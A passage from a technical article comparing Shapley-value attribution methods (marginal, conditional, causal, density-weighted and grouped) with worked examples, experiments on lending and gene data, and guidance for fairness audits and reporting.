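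Conditional scores can be split in the same way, although the indirect part then reflects the information a feature carries about the others, whether or not it influences them. This separates the two meanings of credit for an unused feature without causal knowledge. But it doesn't recover the marginal scores of the features the model uses. In the example, X_1's direct part is 1/4, while its marginal score is 1/2.

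### What causal scores require

To compute causal scores, a user has to supply information that the data often cannot provide. Heskes and colleagues ask for less by accepting a partial order. The user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether the dependence within each group comes from hidden common causes or from mutual influence. The shapr package supports this approach in R and Python, and *shapr* (2025) describes how to specify the order for both asymmetric and causal values.

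Heskes and colleagues tested the method on a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., assuming that the season influences the weather. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, and the temperature was about 13°C on both days. The marginal scores were almost identical for the two predictions and gave most of the credit to temperature. The asymmetric scores gave most of the credit to the season, and the causal scores divided it between season and temperature.

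Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation more natural because 13°C in Washington is low for October but high for December. They acknowledge that user studies are needed to check whether such explanations meet people's needs. The comparison also depends on an assumed causal order, which it does not test.

A wrong causal assumption can change the asymmetric scores a lot. Suppose a model outputs 1 exactly when two independent fair coins differ, and we are explaining a case where they do. Whichever coin joins second gets all the credit, here 1/2, as in the earlier model that multiplies two coins. Averaging over both orders gives each coin 1/4. If a user declares that the first coin influences the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 1/2, even if that influence has zero strength. The causal scores stay at 1/4 each because they depend on what an intervention would change. Frye and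 colleagues advise users to have an expert check any causal information they put in.

Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions. Researchers who publish a causal score should therefore state the causal order they used to compute it.

Causal scores can also depend on impossible inputs. If a hidden common cause links two identical features, the causal rule evaluates the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), as the marginal rule does. The earlier model x_1 + 1000(x_1 − x_2) therefore gets the same scores as before, 500.5 and −500. Asymmetric scores avoid this because they use conditional expectations.

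### Estimating do-Shapley values

The do-Shapley method also defines v(S) as the expected output after an intervention. It requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. When the output is a model's prediction, its results match the causal column in the first three rows of the table. The method does not apply to the fourth row because it does not allow loops in the graph.

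*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of salaries to illustrate how do-Shapley differs from the conditional rule. Learning that an employee has a degree changes her expected age, but giving her a degree would not change her age. The conditional rule includes this change in expectation, and do-Shapley leaves it out.

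Earlier methods needed a separate formula for each coalition to express the effect of an intervention in terms of observed data. With n features there can be 2^n formulas, and each may require its own trained models. Parafita and colleagues instead train one model of how the features arise, structured according to the known graph. To estimate v(S), they fix the features in S, simulate the others in causal order and average the resulting outputs.

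They also prove two results that reduce the number of calculations. First, a feature with no path of arrows to the output scores zero, so an unused feature can receive credit only if it influences a feature the model uses. Second, if a coalition already contains a feature on every path from feature i to the output, adding i does not change the coalition's value. Suppose A influences B and the model reads only B. Once B is fixed, A makes no difference, so {A, B} has the same value as {B}. The algorithm therefore calculates and stores only three of the four coalition values.

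In tests on random graphs with up to 20 features, this algorithm was about ten times as fast as recalculating every coalition value, and about twice as fast as reusing values only when the same coalition recurred. In one test with 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders, it reduced the time from 26 minutes to 21. The gain may be smaller because a sample of orders seldom includes equivalent coalitions when there are so many features. If the model uses every feature directly, the algorithm saves no coalition calculations, since no feature's influence can be blocked.

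Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the graph can still distort the scores. Some questions also cannot be answered from the available data. For example, if X_2 influences X_1 and a hidden factor affects both, data on these two features alone cannot separate the two sources of dependence, so the procedure should stop instead of returning a number. Its theoretical guarantee also assumes that every combination of feature values has a positive probability, which is false when one feature is an exact copy of another.

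### Weighting outputs by density

Yeh and colleagues try to limit the effect of implausible inputs without using causal knowledge. They start from Baseline Shapley, with its fixed baseline x', and multiply the model's output by the probability or density p of the input:

v(S) = f(x_S, x'_rest) × p(x_S, x'_rest)

An extreme output on an impossible input then does not affect the scores, because p is zero there. If two binary features are always identical, the models x_1, x_2 and x_1 + 1000(x_1 − x_2) all receive the same scores.

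Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function that satisfies a set of axioms about f and p together. One axiom requires that a small change in the product f(x)p(x) cause only a small change in v. Their versions of linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom also involve both functions. The dummy axiom, for example, requires a score of zero only for a feature that neither the model's output nor the density depends on. Under their version of efficiency, the scores add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x')p(x') instead of the difference between two predictions.

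An unused feature can therefore receive credit. If two features are identical, the model is f(x) = x_1, the baseline is (0, 0) and the case being explained is (1, 1), only the full coalition has a value above zero. That value is 1/2, so each feature gets 1/4, including x_2, which the model does not use.

Credit can even go to an unused feature that is independent of the used one. Let X_1 be a fair coin and let X_2 independently equal 1 in 90% of cases. For the same model, baseline and case, the values are:

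| Known features | Model output | Probability of the input | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| x_1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| x_2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The attributions are 0.25 for x_1 and 0.20 for x_2. The model does not use x_2, and both standard rules would give it zero, but here it gets credit because x_2 = 1 makes the input more common.

Taufiq and colleagues show that the opposite error is also possible. They use two independent normal features with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model f(x) = exp(x_1²/2). As x_1 moves away from 0, the density falls by the same factor as the output rises, so the product f(x)p(x) depends only on x_2. When the method averages over many baselines, x_1 gets a score of zero for every case, although it is the only feature the model uses. They conclude that density-weighted scores explain the product of the model and the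 density, not the model itself.

Yeh and colleagues tested whether a developer could hide a model's bias from different attribution methods. They trained a neural network on census income data after making the income label depend partly on sex. They then retrained the network to respond to sex in the opposite way on implausible inputs, while keeping its predictions the same for over 99% of the test cases. The scores for sex fell below zero under Baseline Shapley and the marginal rule. The conditional estimates fell by more than half, and the density-weighted scores fell only slightly.

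The drop in the conditional estimates does not mean that exact conditional scores depend on impossible inputs. One of the conditional methods used a second network to estimate v(S), which Yeh and colleagues also retrained. The other used an estimated density, which can give some weight to inputs that never occur. The density-weighted score resisted this manipulation, but the experiment does not show that it correctly measured how much the network used sex.

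An image experiment by the same researchers supports the criticism that the method explains a different quantity. They removed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how quickly the output fell, where lower numbers are better. Baseline Shapley did better on the model's output alone (0.504 against 0.549), but the density-weighted method did better on the output multiplied by the density (0.207 against 0.270).

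### Discarding implausible inputs

Taufiq and colleagues leave the model's output unchanged and discard inputs outside a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

If the intervention changes only the program's inputs, we can compute this by fixing the known features, drawing the absent ones as under the marginal rule, and averaging the outputs for the combinations that lie in Z. In practice, Taufiq and colleagues train a classifier to recognize inputs in Z and weight each combination by the classifier's output.

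The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output within Z. For a fixed region, they are also linear in the model, and the null-player axiom still applies to v. Changes to the model outside Z do not affect the scores.

This method can give nonzero credit to a feature the model does not use. If two binary features are always equal and Z contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), either feature determines the other. For the case (1, 1) and the model f(x) = x_1, each feature again gets 1/4. Taufiq and colleagues criticize the conditional rule for giving similar credit to correlated features when the model uses only one, but their method can do the same.

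If the features agree in only 90% of cases, the method gives the marginal scores, 1/2 and 0, when Z includes the rarer combinations, and 1/4 each when Z excludes them.

The waist model shows the same effect for continuous features. Suppose that waist and BMI have a correlation of 0.8, that a person is one standard deviation above the average on both, and that Z includes only people whose two standardized measurements differ by at most a certain amount. The prediction is 1, and the attributions are:

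| Largest difference allowed in Z | Real cases in Z | Waist | BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 3 | Almost 100% | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Widening the region moves the scores from near the conditional ones (0.6 and 0.4) to near the marginal ones (1 and 0). The last two regions contain almost the same real cases, yet BMI's score is about five times as large in one as in the other. A user who reports such scores should therefore also report how they chose the region.

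### Scoring dependent features as one player

*Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) reduces the conflict by grouping dependent features and treating each group as a single player when forming coalitions.

If the groups are independent, their marginal and conditional scores agree, for the same reason that the two rules agree on independent features. Features within a group can still depend on one another.

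Grouping also removes the impossible inputs in this situation. The marginal rule takes all the values in a group from a single case, so it never separates two copies. Mixing values from different groups creates no impossible inputs either, because independent groups can occur in any combination. If x_1 and x_2 form one group, that group's score at (1, 1) is 1/2 for the model x_1 + 1000(x_1 − x_2), the same as for the model x_1.

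Miroshnikov and colleagues emphasize two further advantages of scoring dependent features together. When dependent features are scored separately, they can split the credit, so that each ranks below a less informative feature that has no copies. Scoring them as a group prevents this. It also reduces the number of coalitions, from 1,048,576 for 20 features to 32 if those features form five groups.

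The agreement depends on finding groups that are independent of each other. Miroshnikov and colleagues form the groups using the maximal information coefficient, which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. It can detect curved relationships, so it would group X_1 with its square even though their correlation is zero. But a measure that compares features in pairs can miss dependence among three, as in the earlier example where X_3 equals 1 exactly when two fair coins differ. If each of those features were its own group, the groups would not be independent, and the two rules could still disagree.

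### Dividing a group's score among its members

Since a group's score does not show which member the model uses, some methods divide it among the members. The Owen value does this by averaging over only those orders in which the members of each group join one after another. Take the earlier model A·B, where the coins have values of 1 and −1, C is an exact copy of B, and all three equal 1. If B and C form a group, the scores are:

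| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, without groups | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Conditional, Owen value | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Marginal, Owen value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The Owen value stops the copy from changing A's score, and both rules give the group a total of 1/2. But they still divide that total differently between B and C, so the paradox remains within the group.

Miroshnikov and colleagues also consider the two-step Shapley value, which can credit C, the unused copy, even under the marginal rule. It first gives each feature its Shapley value in a game that contains only its group, then divides the rest of the group's score equally among the members. In this example, B and C have no effect on the expected output while A is unknown, so both get zero in the first step. The second step divides the group's 1/2 equally, giving C a score of 1/4.

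## Which value function suits which purpose?

Chen and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the choice of value function should depend on the purpose of the attribution. They recommended the marginal rule for attributions that are "true to the model", which describe how one particular model responds to its inputs, and the conditional rule for attributions that are "true to the data", which reflect the correlations among the features. They tested each recommendation with an experiment.

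Conditional scores, though called "true to the data", divide up the output of one fixed model, so they can reveal no more about the data than that model has learned. If a model outputs the same number for everyone, every feature gets a conditional score of zero, however well the features predict the real outcome. Frye and colleagues showed that conditional scores measure information about the outcome itself, but this holds exactly only for a model that predicts as well as possible.

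### Lending

A rejected loan applicant may want to know why the lender turned her down and what she would have to change. Chen and colleagues expected the marginal rule to be more useful to her because it credits only features that the model uses. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and set up to ten of them to their average values, one after another in that order. After each change, they recorded the predicted log odds of default, which is the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. The log odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

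This result follows from arithmetic, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features. Setting feature i to its average lowers the log odds by β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is the feature's marginal attribution. Setting the k features with the largest marginal attributions to their averages therefore lowers the log odds at least as much as doing so for any other k features, so the conditional ranking could at best have tied.

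A small example shows the difference. Suppose the log odds depend on an applicant's debt-to-income ratio and the amount she requests, but not directly on her total debt:

log odds = ratio + 0.6 × amount

All features are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the average. Debt and the ratio have a correlation of 0.8, and the amount is independent of both. The applicant's ratio is 1, her debt is 2 and her requested amount is 1. The marginal attributions are 1 for the ratio, 0 for debt and 0.6 for the amount. The conditional attributions are 0.2 for the ratio, 0.8 for debt and 0.6 for the amount, so debt ranks first and the ratio last.

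| Features set to average | Reduction, marginal ranking | Reduction, conditional ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 0 |
| Two | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Three | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The test changes one input and leaves the others as they were, which a real applicant can't always do. If she pays off debt, her ratio falls too. Suppose each standard deviation of debt raises the ratio by 0.8 standard deviations. Bringing her debt down to the average then lowers her ratio by 1.6 standard deviations and her log odds by 1.6, which is more than she would gain from the change ranked first on the marginal list. Here the conditional ranking happens to put the more useful action first.

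It does so only because debt influences the ratio. Any other unused feature with the same correlation and value would receive the same conditional score, even if it merely shared a cause with the ratio and changing it would not help her. The causal variants of the Shapley value distinguish these cases but require knowing what influences what.

Some features can't change in any useful way. The LendingClub data include age, which an applicant can't move to the average. An applicant with an above-average income would also gain nothing by lowering it. To give practical advice, a lender should start with things the applicant can do, such as paying off a credit card, then update every field that would change as a result and run the model again.

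The marginal rule suits a lender who has to state which entries in an application raised the predicted risk, because a feature the model ignores can't have raised it. Chen and colleagues' experiment shows what such scores mean in a linear model, but it gives little evidence about whether they help applicants.

### Gene discovery

Chen and colleagues' second experiment addressed a problem in cancer research, where the model is only a tool. Researchers measure how active thousands of genes are in patients' cells and want to know which genes determine the response to a drug. Many different models may fit the measurements equally well, and the researchers are not interested in any particular one.

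Chen and colleagues used real gene measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, but simulated the drug response so that they knew which genes determined it. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and defined the response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and so sets many of them to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions over many samples. A random ranking would contain one causal gene in every 25 places on average. The marginal and conditional rankings both did better, and the conditional ranking had more causal genes than the marginal one up to each position in the list.

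The reason lies in how the Lasso treats correlated genes. Suppose gene A affects the response, and gene B has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with A. In a small, noisy sample, the Lasso may keep B and drop A. With normally distributed activity and a coefficient of 1 for B, the average sizes of the attributions are:

| Gene | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| A (causal, dropped) | 0 | 0.36 |
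| B (not causal, kept) | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Under the marginal rule, A ties with every other gene the Lasso dropped, so its place among them is arbitrary. Under the conditional rule, A moves ahead of dropped genes unrelated to the model's output. But if the Lasso correctly keeps A and drops B, the scores are reversed and the harmless gene B moves up the list instead. Spreading credit can therefore add false leads as well as recover lost genes. In this dataset, the recoveries outweighed the false leads. If the Lasso drops a causal gene that is independent of all the other genes taken together, it scores zero under either rule.

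Chen and colleagues then asked whether a different model could spread the credit. They trained an Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients to the Lasso's penalty. For two identical genes that need a total weight of 1, the Lasso's penalty is the same whether one gene gets all the weight or each gets half. The penalty on squares is 1 if one gene gets all the weight and 1/2 if each gets half. The Elastic Net therefore divides the weight equally, and its marginal attributions divide the credit equally too.

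Marginal scores for the Elastic Net recovered more causal genes than marginal scores for the Lasso. According to Chen and colleagues, the Elastic Net's marginal scores did about as well as the Lasso's conditional scores. The conditional calculation took 6 hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

Much of the conditional rule's advantage therefore seems to come from correcting for the Lasso's arbitrary choice among correlated genes. Chen and colleagues did not report conditional scores for the Elastic Net, which would show whether the rule still helps when the model already spreads credit across those genes.

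Researchers can also average SHAP scores over several models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) recommends using at least 25 models trained with different random seeds, so that features with equivalent roles get nearly equal scores. A Lasso's solution normally does not depend on a random seed, so for gene discovery the researchers would have to retrain it on different samples of patients.

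None of these methods identifies causes. In the simulation, the researchers knew that 40 genes caused the response because they had written the formula. In a real cell, a gene can be informative because it responds to the same signal as a causal gene, or because the disease changes its activity. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) advises researchers to decide which kind of association between a feature and the outcome they want to study before choosing a method. If a laboratory can test 50 genes, a ranking that spreads credit is a reasonable way to choose them, because experiments can rule out false leads but would miss any causal gene left off the list.

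A scientist also needs to know whether a score is larger than chance would produce. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) gives confidence intervals for a conditional score that summarizes a feature's importance across all cases. The score measures how much adding the feature to a coalition of known features reduces the squared error in guessing the model's prediction, averaged over coalitions as in the Shapley formula. In 100 simulated datasets of 500 cases each, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature.

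The five features in that simulation were independent, so it did not test the intervals on a redundant feature. Even a perfectly calibrated interval would not resolve the paradox, because a gene that the model ignores can have a score significantly above zero.

### A hiring model that reads only sex

Merrick and Taly argue that conditional scores can mislead a fairness audit. Their example uses the moving company's applicant pool from the first section, but the model now ignores lifting ability and recommends every man and no woman. The average prediction is 0.9. For a man who lifts well, the marginal attributions are 0.10 for sex and 0 for lifting. The conditional attributions are 0.05 each, because every good lifter in the pool is a man, so learning that someone lifts well raises the expected prediction from 0.9 to 1.

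Equal scores suggest that the company cares about lifting ability as much as about sex, which is false. The scores for the other applicants are less misleading:

| Applicant | Share of pool | Marginal: sex, lifting | Conditional: sex, lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who lifts well | 50% | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| Man who does not | 40% | 0.10, 0 | 0.15, −0.05 |
| Woman who does not | 10% | −0.90, 0 | −0.85, −0.05 |

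Under either rule, an auditor examining the rejected women would see that sex accounts for nearly all of their difference from the average. But the conditional score of −0.05 for lifting ability would wrongly suggest that the company held that ability against them.

### A model that leaves out the protected attribute

Suppose the company now removes sex from the model, which then recommends anyone who lifts well. The marginal attribution for sex is zero for every applicant, but the model recommends 56% of the men and none of the women, because no woman in the pool lifts well. Lifting ability acts as a proxy for sex. The conditional attributions reflect this, with a rejected woman receiving −0.25 for sex and −0.25 for lifting.

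Conditional scores have a different blind spot. Compare this model with the one from the first section, which recommends only men who lift well. The two models make the same recommendation for every applicant in the pool. For the man who lifts well, the attributions are:

| Model recommends | Marginal: sex, lifting | Conditional: sex, lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who lifts well | 0, 0.50 | 0.028, 0.472 |
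| Only men who lift well | 0.05, 0.45 | 0.028, 0.472 |

The models have identical conditional scores, although one contains an explicit rule against women. That rule would matter as soon as a woman who lifts well applied. The marginal value function detects it by running the model on such a woman, even though the pool contains none. An auditor could find the rule more directly by changing only the entry for sex in a good lifter's record and running the model again.

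Neither test settles whether the company should be allowed to select on lifting ability. We need evidence about the job to tell whether the work requires that ability or the company may have set a stricter standard than necessary.

### What a score can prove in an audit

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposed using the protected attribute's SHAP values to check for demographic parity, the requirement that predictions be statistically independent of that attribute. Under this proposal, an average size close to zero indicates that the model complies and one well above zero indicates a violation, but both inferences can be wrong.

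*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the first. Let X_1 take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 with equal probability, let the protected attribute be X_2 = X_1², and let the model output x_1. The model ignores X_2, so the marginal score of X_2 is zero. Its conditional score is also zero, because the expected output is zero for either value of X_2. But the outputs are 1 or −1 when X_2 = 1, and 2 or −2 when X_2 = 4. A company that accepts everyone with an output above 1.5 therefore accepts half of the group with X_2 = 4 and nobody from the other group.

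A non-zero attribution also does not show whether a model's outputs satisfy parity. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and B's distribution of test scores is the same as A's but shifted down by 10 points. If a model adds 10 points to the test score of each member of B, its outputs have the same distribution in both groups. Yet the marginal attribution of group membership is +5 for members of B and −5 for members of A. The conditional attribution can also be non-zero, because membership changes the expected output once the test score is known.

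Mougan and colleagues prove that zero scores are equivalent to parity for a linear model whose features, including the protected one, are all independent. But independence rules out proxies, and proxies are the main reason to audit a model that leaves out the protected attribute.

When scores are calculated exactly, a non-zero marginal score proves that the model uses the protected attribute, but not that it disadvantages anyone. The model may not use the attribute at all if only the conditional score is non-zero, which proves just that the attribute carries information about the prediction in some state of knowledge. A score of zero, whether marginal or conditional, does not prove that the groups have the same outcomes.

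To check demographic parity, an auditor should compare the groups' outcomes directly. That comparison can mislead when a group is small. If a company picks ten people at random from 20 applicants, two of whom are women, it rejects both women 24% of the time. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* therefore replaces fixed thresholds for the gap between groups with statistical tests that account for group size.

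### Comparing attributions between groups

Auditors can learn more by comparing attributions between groups than by looking only at the protected attribute's score. Each person's attributions add up to their prediction minus the overall average, so the differences between two groups' average attributions add up to the gap between the groups' average predictions. In the model that recommends anyone who lifts well, the gap between men and women is 0.56. The marginal rule assigns all of it to lifting ability, so an auditor knows to examine the lifting requirement.

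Mougan and colleagues propose a stricter test based on a similar comparison. They define equal treatment as statistical independence between a person's attributions and the protected attribute. To test for this, they train a second model to predict each person's group from the attributions of the other features. The original model fails if the second model predicts better than chance on new data. Equal treatment implies demographic parity, because if the attributions are independent of the group, so is their sum.

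The reverse does not hold, because a model can satisfy demographic parity while its attributions differ between groups. In one example, the model adds two features. One group has values around 2 for the first feature and around −2 for the second, and the values are swapped in the other group. The totals have the same distribution in both groups, so the model satisfies demographic parity. But the marginal attribution of the first feature averages about +2 in one group and −2 in the other, and the test detects the difference.

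Whether this counts as unequal treatment is debatable, since the model applies the same formula to everyone. For a linear model, the marginal attribution of each feature it uses is a shifted and rescaled version of that feature. The model therefore passes the test only if the features it uses have the same joint distribution in both groups. An employer who scored all applicants' experience and qualifications by the same rule could fail the test because one group had more experience and the other more qualifications.

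Raskutti and colleagues trace disagreements of this kind to different meanings of irrelevance. Demographic parity requires the protected attribute to be uninformative about the prediction. Equalized odds requires it to be uninformative among people with the same true outcome, so that error rates are equal across groups. Counterfactual fairness is defined in causal terms. An auditor has to choose the criterion first, because attribution scores can't determine which one is appropriate.

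### What recent work recommends

Researchers still give conflicting advice. In February 2026, Olsen and Christensen described conditional Shapley values as standard. In the same month, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* described marginal values as dominant in recent work and noted that the most widely used software adopts them. According to *shapr*, marginal values can lead to misleading conclusions when features are highly dependent. Rozenfeld, of the bank Capital One, advises against conditional values whenever features are correlated.

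Gnasso holds, much as Chen and colleagues do, that the two rules estimate different quantities and that the conditional one is appropriate for asking which features carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data. This position is more defensible than a general preference for either rule, since neither the warning in *shapr* nor Rozenfeld's objection to causal readings applies to every question.

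Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that studies should report along with their attributions. Three of the items bear directly on redundant features:

- The reference data, including how many cases the researchers used and where they came from.
- The value function, named explicitly as marginal, conditional or something else.
- The known failure modes that could affect the results, such as correlated features.

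They include the second item because "the Shapley value of feature i" does not identify a single number until the researcher names the value function. Under another item, researchers state what counts as a feature and how they grouped features. For conditional scores, they should also list any column that the model ignores but the explanation covers, because adding such a column can change all the other scores. The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard.

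For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to report interventional TreeSHAP scores by default and to discuss conditional scores too when a correlation is structural, for example when one column is a function of another. This advice is sensible for explaining a model, and the marginal rule creates the most impossible inputs when relationships are structural. But to compute the conditional scores, researchers need software such as shapr, not TreeSHAP's path-dependent mode.

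One of the checklist's worked examples describes a credit-risk model with 14 features and 1,000 reference cases, in which income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. Sarpong and Commey warn that marginal scores give the two features too little credit for their joint effect, but this is not always true. If the pair is independent of the other features and contributes a separate term to the prediction, both rules give the pair the same total and differ only in how they divide it.

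The following table matches common questions to a value function, or to another test where neither value function gives the answer.

| Question | What to use | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use this feature? | Marginal scores, or change the input and rerun the model | A score of zero for one case does not rule out use |
| Which entries moved this prediction away from the average? | Marginal scores | Impossible inputs can distort them |
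| What could an applicant do to get a better result? | Simulate the action and rerun the model, or use causal scores | Both require knowledge of what influences what |
| What does this feature reveal about the prediction when others are unknown? | Conditional scores | They depend on the list of features and on the estimation method |
| Which features carry information about the real outcome? | Conditional scores of an accurate model, or retraining without the feature | Retraining gives copies low scores |
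| Which genes should a laboratory test first? | Conditional scores, or marginal scores of a model that spreads weight | A high score does not show a causal effect |
| Does a model apply an explicit rule about sex? | Marginal scores, or change only the entry for sex | Neither detects proxies |
| Do men and women get different outcomes? | Compare the outcomes directly | Small groups give uncertain results |
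| Which inputs account for the difference in outcomes? | Compare average marginal scores between the groups | They do not show whether using those inputs is justified |
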